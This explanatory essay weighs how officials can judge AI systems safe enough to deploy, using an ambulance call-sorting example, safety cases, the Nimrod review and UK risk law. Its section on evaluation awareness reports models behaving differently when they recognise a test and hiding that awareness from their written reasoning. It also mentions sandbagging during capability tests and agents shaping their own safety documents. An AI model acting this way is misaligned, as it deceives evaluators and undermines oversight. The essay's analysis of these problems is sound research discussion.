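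The test calls may also be less independent than they look. A supplier that is short of real calls might take 300 and reword each one ten times to make 3,000. If the system handles one version of a heart attack call correctly, it will probably handle the other nine, so the extra versions add little evidence. In the worst case, the 3,000 calls amount to only 300 independent tests, and the limit rises to 1 in 100, or 2,000 dangerous errors a year. The head of operations should therefore find out where the calls came from before relying on their number.

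A failure rate measured by random testing is also valid only if nobody is trying to cause failures. Some callers will learn which words bring an ambulance fastest and use them for a sprained ankle, which delays help for somebody else. People search for requests that get past a general-purpose model's safeguards and publish the ones that work. A failure that would occur once in a million random tests can then happen thousands of times a day. More random testing does not help, because attackers do not choose their requests at random. Testers have to attack the system themselves, and if they fail, that shows only that those testers did not find an attack that works.

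Updates are a problem because calls handled without a dangerous error are evidence only about the version that handled them. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the harm a bad fix can do to reliability is "unbounded", and that running the software for a long time afterwards seemed to be the only way to become confident in a fix. If the supplier updates the ambulance system every month, each version handles about 16,700 calls. Even if staff checked every call and found no dangerous errors, the limit for that version would be 36 errors a year, and the supplier would already be replacing it. Monitoring after acceptance can catch a bad update, but cannot show in advance that the next one is safe. The service can carry evidence over from the old version only if somebody can explain why the change should not matter.

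### Models that recognise a test

This arithmetic also assumes that a system behaves the same in testing as in service. Large language models can pick up signs that a conversation is a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, a run without failures shows only how it behaves when tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models distinguish tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models questions about each one, such as whether the exchange seemed to arise from a real need. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI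 and Google did better than its predecessors. Because the researchers asked the models outright, the results do not show whether a model makes this distinction unprompted, or behaves differently when it does.

*Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers took 313 forbidden requests, wrapped each in a role-play meant to get round a model's refusals, and put them to 17 models in eight settings with different hints about testing, which produced 42,568 responses. When the hints made a model more likely to note in its written reasoning that this was a test, it also tended to give more safe answers. To find out whether recognition was the cause, the researchers wrote the opening of the reasoning themselves, stating that this was an evaluation. The rate of safe answers rose by 33 per cent on average.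 For QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, it rose from 9 to 98 per cent.

Those effects are very large, but a sentence about a safety evaluation may remind a model of safety as well as of testing, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a later study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that adding or removing such statements had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

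Test awareness can also make a model behave worse. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem changed models' internal activity directly to make them more or less likely to treat a situation as a test. The Qwen3 model normally carried out 20 per cent of a set of harmful tasks, and 42 per cent when steered away from test awareness. Steering QwQ towards test awareness raised its rate from 36 to 56 per cent, perhaps because the model took the task for a harmless exercise. An official therefore cannot correct for test awareness by marking every result down a little.

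Reading a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test is not a reliable check either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that in all six open models studied, internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's written responses gave no sign of suspicion, and the internal signal hardly predicted which ones would. Anthropic has tried to translate a model's internal activity into text. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, this method found awareness of testing in more than 5 per cent of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model had never mentioned it. The method also raised false alarms on about 4 per cent of real traffic, so a result just above 5 per cent is very weak evidence of awareness.

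None of these experiments involved sorting emergency calls, and most were about refusing harmful requests, so they don't show that the ambulance system performs better with an actor than with a real patient. But if the supplier built it on a language model, the head of operations can take the easy precaution of running it silently on live calls while the call-takers do the sorting. The system then has no test to recognise. This also largely addresses the concern about unrepresentative calls.

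Testers of general-purpose models often cannot do the same, because they cannot wait for a real user to ask for help with something terrible. The problem seems to be getting worse. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Sonnet 5 model mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models had. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

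## What must a safety case show before an official signs it?

The 3,000 clean test calls are useful to the head of operations only if certain conditions hold, such as that they resemble the service's real calls. A safety case lists each condition with the evidence for it, so that a reader can check it and see what follows if it fails.

### A small safety case for the ambulance service

A safety case starts with a main claim about one system in one use and setting. The writer divides this claim into smaller ones until each rests directly on a piece of evidence, such as a test log. Any reader can then raise a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt one of the claims. The writer must answer it or record it as open.

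For the ambulance service, the top claim might be that version 1 of the AI system, when sorting calls in this control room, makes a dangerous error on no more than 1 call in 1,000, which is half the call-takers' rate. The rule of three lets the service make this claim with 95 per cent confidence if four smaller claims are true.

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The system made no dangerous errors in 3,000 test calls | The supplier's test log |
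| The test calls were separate emergencies and a fair sample of this service's calls | The supplier's account of where it got the recordings |
| The answers that the supplier counted as right really were right | Two clinicians' separate judgements of every call |
| The service will run the version that the supplier tested | The version number, and a contract term against unannounced updates |

The medical director reads the draft and raises two doubts, both about the second claim. The first is that the supplier may have reworded a few hundred calls to make 3,000. The supplier provides the date and incident number of every recording, and the service's staff check them and find that each recording comes from a separate emergency. That answers the doubt, and the writer keeps a record of both the doubt and the answer.

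The other doubt is that none of the recorded callers needed an interpreter. Suppose that 1 in 20 of the service's callers do, which is 10,000 calls a year. The supplier has no recordings of such calls, so this defeater stays open, and the service can no longer make the top claim as written. The test puts no limit on errors in those 10,000 calls, so the system could get all of them wrong.

The service can still make the narrower claim that the system makes no more than 1 dangerous error per 1,000 calls from people who don't need an interpreter. That allows up to 190 dangerous errors a year in 190,000 calls. The other 10,000 calls would go to the call-takers, who would make about 20 dangerous errors if they did as well on these calls as on the rest. The total of about 210 is still far below the present 400. But the narrower claim also requires evidence that the service can identify calls that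 need an interpreter before the system rates them.

### Assurance 2.0

A busier medical director might have missed the interpreter problem. The people who write a safety case are usually trying to get a system accepted, so they tend to read the evidence in its favour. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose requiring these writers to search for doubts about the case, called defeaters, and log them, as engineers already do with hazards.

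Their standard for a finished case is "indefeasibility". The case's writers must have dealt with every doubt they found, and no credible doubt may remain that would change the conclusion. Lesser doubts can remain if people have examined them and made a conscious decision about them. By this standard, the head of operations cannot sign for the claim about all callers, but could sign for the narrower one with the interpreter problem recorded.

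A defeater may show that the evidence is too weak or has too little to do with the claim, as the missing interpreter calls do. Philosophers call this undercutting. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recording of a dangerous error that the supplier left out of its log.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. The ambulance service's four claims don't quite do this, because the test could be misleading in some fifth way. The writer has to add a side claim that there is no fifth way, and find evidence for it. Until that evidence is found, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a placeholder that reads, in effect, "something missing here". They intend it for unfinished cases, but with a machine-learning system it may never be removed, and the official should then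 treat it as an open defeater.

Evidence also has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers need a reliable way to judge whether a program has passed its tests, and they cite their method's success on the previous version. The requirements have changed slightly since then. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence is worthless, because success with the old requirements doesn't show whether the method works for the new ones.

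To weigh evidence e for a claim c, they compare how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false (written ¬c). One measure they recommend is

[P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)]

The score is close to 1 for strong evidence, zero for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the supplier says that its system makes a dangerous error on 1 call in 10,000. Such a system would get through 3,000 test calls without a dangerous error about 74 per cent of the time. A system no better than the call-takers would do so 0.25 per cent of the time, so the test scores 0.99 as evidence against that possibility. A system with an error rate of 1 in 2,000 would do so 22 per cent of the time, so the test scores only 0.54 against that possibility. The test is therefore excellent evidence that the system beats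 the call-takers on calls like these, but mediocre evidence that it is as good as the supplier says. The score is zero for callers who need an interpreter. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept a judgement of low, medium or high in most cases, and think the main benefit comes from having to ask how strong the evidence is.

A review by Graydon and Holloway, cited by Bloomfield and Rushby, examined 12 methods for expressing confidence in a whole safety case as one number and found that all of them could give implausible results. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's own, simpler rule, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each smaller claim, provided every step is deductive and the smaller claims are independent. Four claims each held with 95 per cent confidence give 81 per cent confidence in the top claim, and twenty give 36 per cent. A long case may therefore deserve less confidence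 than a short one, even if each of its claims is convincing.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes another method, which is to count the defeaters and report how many the writers have resolved. The ambulance service's case would score one out of two. But its writer could add eighteen trivial defeaters, resolve them all and score nineteen out of twenty without fixing the interpreter problem.

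Two of Bloomfield and Rushby's other suggestions seem more useful to an official. One is to have a separate team write a "countercase" arguing that the system is unsafe, which needs only one strong defeater to succeed. The other is to make a weaker claim with more confidence. The 3,000 calls support an error rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, but they support a rate below 1 in 500, which is the call-takers' own rate, with 99.75 per cent confidence. If the head of operations only needs to know that the system is no worse than the present arrangement, the second claim is the better one to sign.

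### Arguments for frontier AI models

A frontier AI developer cannot limit its top claim to one setting, such as a control room, because its customers use the model for almost anything. Most frontier safety cases therefore limit the claim to catastrophic harm. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would prevent one, the model is trustworthy enough not to cause one, or other trusted AI systems judge it safe. Most work so far concerns the first two.

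An inability argument begins with a red team, whose members think like attackers and list ways in which users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe. The team then designs "proxy tasks", chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out any plan on the list. Engineers fine-tune the model, which means training it further, so that it does as well on the tasks as it can. If it still fails, the developer concludes that it cannot carry out the plans.

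Each step suggests a defeater. Attackers may think of a plan the red team missed, or the proxy tasks may be harder than the plan. The fine-tuning may not bring out everything the model can do, particularly if the model recognises the test and holds back. A new tool or a better prompt can also give a released model abilities it lacked in testing.

Barrett and colleagues identify a further problem in the Google DeepMind case that they adapted. DeepMind described it as an inability argument about scheming, but its writers assumed that Google's own staff would oversee the model, and a customer gets the model without that oversight. The case also concerned only "severe" harm, which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion. Both the reviewers and DeepMind's writers had found defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, that nobody had resolved. Barrett and colleagues expect that developers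 will soon be unable to make inability arguments for their most capable models, and cite the stealth that an OpenAI agent showed in a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

As models become more capable, developers will have to rely more on safeguards to argue that their systems are safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through one such argument about the misuse of a model for cyberattacks, which includes the claim that monitoring detects all novel attacks within one day. A single novel attack that monitoring missed or took more than a day to detect would disprove that claim. Even if the claim is true, it helps only if a day is soon enough to stop the damage.

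When someone raises a defeater like this, the developer can show that it is mistaken, change the system to remove the problem, or record it as residual risk for the decision-maker to accept. The researchers assumed for the exercise that the remaining doubt was minor and concerned only the speed of detection. They note that Bloomfield and Rushby do not specify how much doubt is too much. The decision-maker has to set that threshold, preferably before seeing the results.

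### The Nimrod's safety case

The most serious objection to safety cases is that people can produce a long and expensive one without finding out whether the system is safe. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review, quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review's summary, reproduced by Parallel Project Training, reports that BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". These included Hazard H73, the risk of fire from a hot pipe, which the ministry's team later rated "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Most people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

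The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod might have objected, but they had no part in preparing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the final sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the compartment where a fire later started.

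Haddon-Cave found the same habits across military safety cases and called the result "paper safety". Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote very long documents, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process rather than whether the argument was sound. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints years earlier in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash.

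These findings count against Assurance 2.0 as well. Haddon-Cave warns that diagrams of claims and evidence, some of them yards long, can impress people without convincing them of anything. Assurance 2.0 requires writers to add side claims and defeaters, which make the diagram bigger. On the other hand, Bloomfield and Rushby require somebody to decide on doubts like the Nimrod's open hazards. But no notation can make people read a safety case, and the ministry's team did not read BAE's reports closely enough to notice that BAE had marked those hazards as open.

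Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly. He recommended that the ministry keep them but write them in-house, make them much shorter and give front-line staff a major role. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", because writers who set out to show that a system is safe will generally succeed. He agreed with two University of York specialists that the writer should argue that the risks are under control, and state where they are not. Outside defence, Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, includes an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings in its guide for inspectors.

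The review concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. That is plausible, since the risk was already listed as H73. The conclusion gives weaker support for using safety cases on AI systems, because the worst failure may be one that nobody has listed.

### Do frontier AI safety cases count as safety cases?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Clymer and others justify using safety cases by pointing to their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is relevant only if AI developers do what those industries do.

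Feakins and colleagues mainly object that frontier AI safety cases start too late. In aviation, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and keep it up to date until the aircraft is scrapped. Frontier AI developers mostly start theirs when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe because testers could not find anything seriously wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". An AI developer working this way would also have to explain what it left out of the training data, and why it chose one design over a more dangerous one.

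One of their smaller complaints is that a published example bases its claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on test results, with no argument to connect the two. Another is that writers who consider only catastrophes have trouble saying when a known fault becomes a hazard. If a model sometimes pursues the wrong goal, it seems odd to call this a hazard only once the damage reaches billions of dollars.

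The defenders have a partial answer. Clymer and colleagues say that they are concerned with deployment decisions, and that others could adapt their framework to decisions about training. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues offer their outline of an inability argument as an illustration, and explicitly do not claim that such a case would be sufficient, even for near-term systems. The critics describe this work as rigorous and "immensely influential", and accept that many of the quantitative methods used in older industries may not work for frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues, who are closer to the critics, warn that some emerging safety practices for frontier AI may undermine established risk management.

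Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues cite, raises a more radical objection. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, and that writing safety cases harms their reasoning. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. Both sides would presumably object to a developer writing up the argument in the last two weeks before release.

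The critics seem right about timing, which matters even to a buyer who had no influence over the design. The head of operations can ask the supplier when it began the safety case and what it changed as a result. If the supplier can show that it found a problem with whispering callers in the first year and retrained the system, that is some evidence that it looks for problems and fixes them. If nothing in the case ever led to a change, the supplier probably wrote it to satisfy the customer.

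### What the signer has to understand

An official also has to understand the safety case before signing. Barrett and colleagues propose a written statement of that understanding, and describe in some detail what it should cover and how others could check it. They build on *Understanding* (2026), in which Bloomfield applies the philosopher Catherine Elgin's ideas to safety cases. One of these ideas is the "felicitous falsehood", a simplification that is not strictly true but is true enough to be helpful. The rule of three depends on one, because it treats emergency calls as independent draws from an unchanging pool. The official should know that this is a simplification and have some idea of when it stops being true enough.

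Barrett and colleagues list four things the official must understand: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself (including what follows if it is wrong), and why they face this decision rather than another. The last is easy to forget. The head of operations might understand the ambulance system perfectly and never ask whether the service should instead hire more call-takers, or use the system only to flag calls that a human may have misjudged.

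For each of these, the official should be able to do five things:

- **Reason:** trace how the main claims follow from the evidence, for example why 3,000 clean calls support a limit of 1 in 1,000.
- **Explain:** put the argument into ordinary words for somebody who wants to challenge it.
- **Predict:** work out what would happen if something changed, such as the service taking over calls from a neighbouring region.
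- **Challenge:** come up with plausible defeaters.
- **Revise:** say how the case would have to change to support the decision, and whether that is feasible.

Barrett and colleagues suspect that prediction will be a particularly important ability to test. They also suggest asking the official to defend the case without help from an AI system, or to respond to a plausible but flawed argument written by an AI. These exercises have a further purpose when the system under review is a capable AI agent, because it might influence the documents about its own safety, for instance by making them too complicated for anyone to follow.

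The statement lists gaps in understanding and records whether the decision depends on each one. The head of operations may not know how the system turns speech into text. That is probably harmless, because the test covered the whole system and any mistakes in the text would have affected the results. Not knowing how the supplier chose the recordings is much more serious, because the limit of 1 in 1,000 depends on how they were chosen. In that case the official has to find out, rely on somebody who knows, or decline to decide.

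Under this method, an official may rely on somebody else if the official can say why that person deserves trust. Barrett and colleagues call this "warranted deference". The head of operations could reasonably defer to the two clinicians on whether a patient needed an ambulance at once, after checking that they worked separately and had no connection with the supplier. The ministry's Nimrod team also deferred to experts but had no such grounds, because it did not check BAE's work and its independent adviser had not read the reports.

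Barrett and colleagues spent 12 weeks trying the method on their fictional robotics firm, with a team of four playing experts and decision-makers. The team could not make a convincing case for deploying the AI coding agent as first proposed, so it narrowed the agent's use, added safeguards, and changed the decision to whether to invest in further safeguards and evidence. When team members wrote their statements of understanding, they found gaps in their knowledge of the case they had helped to build.

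These results are encouraging, but they come from a small exercise in which the method's inventors were also its users. Nobody has yet tried the tests of understanding, so it is unknown whether officials who passed would make better decisions, or whether busy officials would agree to take them. Barrett and colleagues also do not settle how long a chain of deference can be. A chief executive may defer to a chief technology officer, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Even if each has good reason to trust the next, the chief executive may still be signing for a system they barely understand.

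### Can one person fairly answer for it?

It may be unfair to hold one person responsible for a system that nobody fully understands. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studied accidents involving automated systems and found that people may blame a human who had only limited control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, as summarised by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and the technology keeps its reputation. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, whom US regulations make responsible for the whole flight even though software controls a modern aircraft for most of it.

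A risk owner could easily end up in the same position. The supplier built the system, the board wanted it, and the head of operations signed the form. If the system then fails in a way no test would have revealed, everyone else can blame the head of operations for signing.

The Ministry of Defence's response to the Nimrod review suggests a reply to Elish. In December 2009 it accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, and Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, particularly welcomed the ministry's plan for an entirely new structure of duty holders. The review had severely criticised ten individuals as well as their organisations, so vague responsibility had not protected them from blame, but the blame came only after the crew had died. A duty holder knows about the responsibility beforehand and can refuse.

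That reply works only if the official really can refuse, and it limits what the official can fairly answer for. Much of the review's criticism concerned things people could have done at the time, such as reading the reports before signing. By the same standard, it would be fair to ask whether the head of operations looked at the open defeaters and had good reason to accept them, but not to blame him or her for failing to foresee what no competent person could have foreseen.

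The call-takers are closer to Elish's pilots. If the service requires them to confirm every call the system rates as able to wait, the last person to approve a fatal mistake will be a call-taker who had a few seconds to decide and no say in whether the service uses the system. A head of operations who relies on this check should therefore treat it as a claim in the safety case that needs its own evidence.

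## How should the risk be weighed against the cost of refusing?

A safety case can show how much risk remains, but the official still has to decide whether that is too much. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives figures for this decision in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which sorts risks into three regions.

| Region | Yearly risk of death for one person | What follows |
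|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must stop or change, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in 1 million | People may accept the risk for the sake of the benefits, if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | HSE usually asks for nothing more |

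HSE also proposes limiting the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site to 1 in 5,000 per year. It based this limit on Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames where ministers had judged the risk to local people just tolerable. HSE calls all these figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite", because most industries keep risks well below them and public concern often matters more.

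To use the figures, the head of operations would have to convert dangerous errors into deaths. Suppose that 1 dangerous error in 20 kills the patient and that the service covers 2 million people. At the tested limit of 200 errors a year, the AI system would cause 10 deaths, a yearly risk of 1 in 200,000 for each resident. The call-takers' 400 errors would cause 20 deaths, or 1 in 100,000. Both risks are tolerable, but they are averaged over all residents, including those who never call and are in no danger from either. Each call carries a risk of 1 in 20,000 with the AI system and 1 in 10,000 with the call-takers, so a heart patient who calls three times a year is over the public limit either way. Whether the risk is tolerable therefore depends on who counts as exposed. HSE also designed its limits for dangers that an activity creates, whereas most of these callers were already in danger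 when they called.

### What ALARP needs to know

A tolerable risk must also be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a test from a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a coal mine. The owner may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives the extreme examples of spending £1 million to save five staff from bruised knees, which is obviously grossly disproportionate, and to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people, which obviously is not.

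Owners must therefore sometimes pay more for a measure than it is worth in money. No court has said how much more. In its guide to cost-benefit analysis, HSE gives the rules of thumb its nuclear inspectors use: a measure may cost up to three times its benefit for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high ones.

The calculation needs the cost of the measure, the likelihood and severity of the harm, how far the measure would reduce the risk, and a value for preventing a death, which HSE put at about £1 million in 2001. Suppose that a team of nurses reviewing the AI system's ratings would prevent half the deaths it causes, at a cost of £3 million a year. If the error rate is as high as the test results allow, the team would save five lives a year, worth £5 million, and the service would have to pay up to twice that, or £10 million. But if the supplier is right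 that the system makes only 1 dangerous error in 10,000 calls, the team would save one life every two years, and any cost above £1 million a year would be grossly disproportionate. HSE advises varying uncertain assumptions to see whether the answer changes. Here, the service would have to fund the team in the first case but not in the second, and 3,000 test calls are too few to show which answer is right.

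ALARP can also count against refusal. If the AI system would halve the current number of dangerous errors, buying it is a safety measure, and the service would need a good reason not to buy it.

### When the probability is missing

The House of Lords confirmed in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990) that the weighing must include the likelihood of the harm, so an official with no idea of the likelihood cannot complete the test. This can result from what HSE calls uncertainty, where people know what could go wrong but not how likely or how bad it is, or from what it calls ignorance, where they are unaware of something that matters. An AI failure that nobody has thought of is a case of ignorance. HSE's remedy for ignorance is to consult people from many disciplines and be open about the work, so that somebody might notice what is missing.

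HSE takes a precautionary approach when there is good reason to think that serious harm could occur but the evidence is too poor to assess it. Assessors then construct credible scenarios and act as though one of them were true. For example, they might assume that a suspect chemical causes cancer and impose strict controls on it. HSE does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, although it accepts that a thorough search that keeps finding nothing "may be indicative".

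Regulators can also refuse something without relying on an estimate of how often accidents would happen, if they do not trust anyone to control it. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because it is very difficult to keep people from being exposed to it. HSE's nuclear inspectors would not license a reactor of the Chernobyl type, because under some conditions a rise in power makes the power rise further.

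New technology often has no established good practice. HSE then expects people to follow whatever good practice does apply, and then to adopt any further measure unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. That is sensible advice for an ambulance service choosing safeguards, but it doesn't settle whether to accept the system if the safeguards might miss something.

### Attempts to set a number for frontier AI

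Frontier AI has no equivalent of HSE's figures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, but developers of general-purpose AI cannot. AI companies mostly describe their thresholds in words, such as "meaningful uplift" to somebody making a biological weapon. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does include numbers. According to Jackson and colleagues, it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. HSE's limit for major accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency. Without one, the California definition can't be used to decide whether a chance of 1 in 5,000 is too high.

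Researchers have proposed two main ways to estimate the missing probability. One, by Murray and colleagues, breaks an attack into steps. Suppose 100 criminal groups a year attempt a certain cyberattack, 2 per cent succeed, and each success does £10 million of damage. The expected damage is £20 million a year. Experts then look at a model's test scores and estimate how much the model would help the attackers. If it raises the number of attempts to 150 and the success rate to 4 per cent, the expected damage rises to £60 million. A regulator could set a limit on that increase. But if the experts' estimates of the success rate range from 1 to 8 per cent, the expected damage could be anywhere from £15 million, which is less than without the model, to £120 million.

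The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Analysts update these probabilities as evidence arrives. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends this method because there is still no wide agreement on when a risk becomes intolerable. A network can include defences as well as attacks, and a high enough probability of harm could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. But each added cause can multiply the number of probabilities to estimate, and a standard network cannot represent attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to each other.

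Both methods are short of data. Jackson and colleagues explain that test scores show whether a model has an ability, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Incident reports rarely record what part AI played. Experts can fill some gaps, but they struggle to give informed estimates without data to calibrate them. As more attackers use AI, it also becomes harder to find out how often they would have succeeded without it.

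Many developers avoid the problem by estimating only how much risk a new model adds compared with human performance, a competitor's model or their own previous model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can hide a steady rise in total risk. If five releases in a row each raise the risk by 10 per cent, it ends up 61 per cent higher, although no single release looked alarming. Developers also have not agreed on how to combine different risks, or whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to rule out a model.

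### Three rules for choosing anyway

An official who lacks reliable probabilities can still estimate them roughly and choose the option with the best expected outcome, meaning the average of the possible results weighted by their likelihood. At the tested limit, the AI system makes 200 errors, compared with 400 for the alternative. But suppose it might also have a fault that would cause 20,000 dangerous errors before anybody noticed. If the chance of this is 1 in 50 a year, the expected total rises to 600 and the official should refuse. If it is 1 in 200, the total is only 300 and the official should accept. Nobody at the ambulance service could tell those two probabilities apart, so the decision would depend on a guess.

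The rule can give a bizarre answer even if the probabilities are exact. A system that made no dangerous errors in 99 years out of 100 and 39,000 in the remaining year would average 390 a year. That is fewer than the call-takers make, but at 1 death per 20 errors, its errors would kill 1,950 people in the bad year. HSE makes a similar objection to rules that only balance costs against benefits, because they put no upper limit on risk. HSE believes that some consequences are too extreme to accept however unlikely they are.

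A more cautious official might compare the worst possible outcome of each option and choose the less terrible one, a rule decision theorists call maximin. The AI system could, in principle, misjudge every urgent call, so the official refuses it. The official would still refuse it after a million test calls without an error, because no test can make the worst case impossible, so maximin ignores all the evidence. The call-takers have a worst case too, since a fire or an epidemic could leave nobody to answer the phones, and then maximin gives no basis for choosing between them and the AI system. HSE finds that basing decisions on worst cases systematically overestimates risk, alarms people unnecessarily and costs too much.

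The remaining rule is to take precautions only against irreversible harm and to use ordinary estimates for everything else. It is a narrower version of the precautionary principle adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, which covered "serious or irreversible" damage to the environment. In an ambulance service, the rule is too strict or too lax, depending on what counts as irreversible. If death counts, the rule would forbid both the AI system and the call-takers, because either could make a fatal mistake. If only harm that spreads beyond anyone's control counts, the rule would require no precautions against a system that leaves thousands of patients in agony for hours but kills nobody.

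The last rule makes more sense when applied to the decision itself. A service that keeps its call-takers can reverse a mistaken acceptance the same day, but one that makes them redundant could need many months to recruit and train replacements. The official should therefore want much better evidence before letting the call-takers go than before switching the system on.

Analysts of climate and disaster risk sometimes use robust decision making, which tests each option against many possible futures without requiring a probability for each. Ziosi and colleagues consider such methods largely untested for frontier AI. For a narrower system such as the ambulance service's, even a short list of futures is informative.

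### The case for accepting

Refusing the AI system leaves the call-takers' 400 dangerous errors a year in place. Even if the system made errors at the tested limit, accepting it would mean 200 fewer a year, or about 17 a month, provided that the test was sound. At that rate, delaying acceptance for six months to look for unknown failure modes would add 100 dangerous errors. Since no search can show that none are left, a cautious official could always ask for six months more. HSE calls putting off a decision by asking for more information "paralysis by analysis".

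Nobody has a complete list of the call-takers' failure modes either. They get tired, mishear accents and sometimes panic, probably in ways no manager has written down. The service tolerates this because it can count the results, and it seems inconsistent to require a complete list only for the machine. The victims of a refusal are also easy to overlook. If a call-taker tells a dying patient to wait, that patient is counted among the usual 400, and nobody asks who refused the AI system.

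Society has accepted other technologies despite the deaths they cause. HSE points out that electricity kills several people in Britain every year but saves many more, for example by heating homes and running life-support machines.

A large Swedish trial of breast screening supports this argument. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the usual kind, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read it, and helped them spot cancers.

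The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This is a good measure of failure because it includes cancers that the AI system and the radiologists both missed. With AI there were 1.55 per 1,000 women, 12 per cent fewer than the 1.76 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether AI made screening worse. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20 per cent. The confidence interval ran from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more, so the AI system narrowly passed.

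Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer correctly got a negative result. The radiologists also had less reading to do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the researchers had checked for harm earlier. Among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, and the researchers took this as evidence that detection had not declined.

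Gommers and colleagues conclude that clinics may consider adopting this kind of screening. They did not need a list of every way the AI system could misread a mammogram, because any serious weakness that was common enough would have shown up in the results.

The ambulance service could run a similar trial by randomly assigning calls to the AI system or a call-taker. It would need about 47,000 calls, or roughly three months of traffic, to have a four in five chance of detecting a drop in errors from 1 in 500 calls to 1 in 1,000. The Swedish trial was safer because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and because a missed cancer usually takes months to become dangerous, which gave the researchers time to check, whereas an emergency call leaves only minutes. A trial is also unlikely to reveal a fault that occurs once in ten years, or one introduced by the next update.

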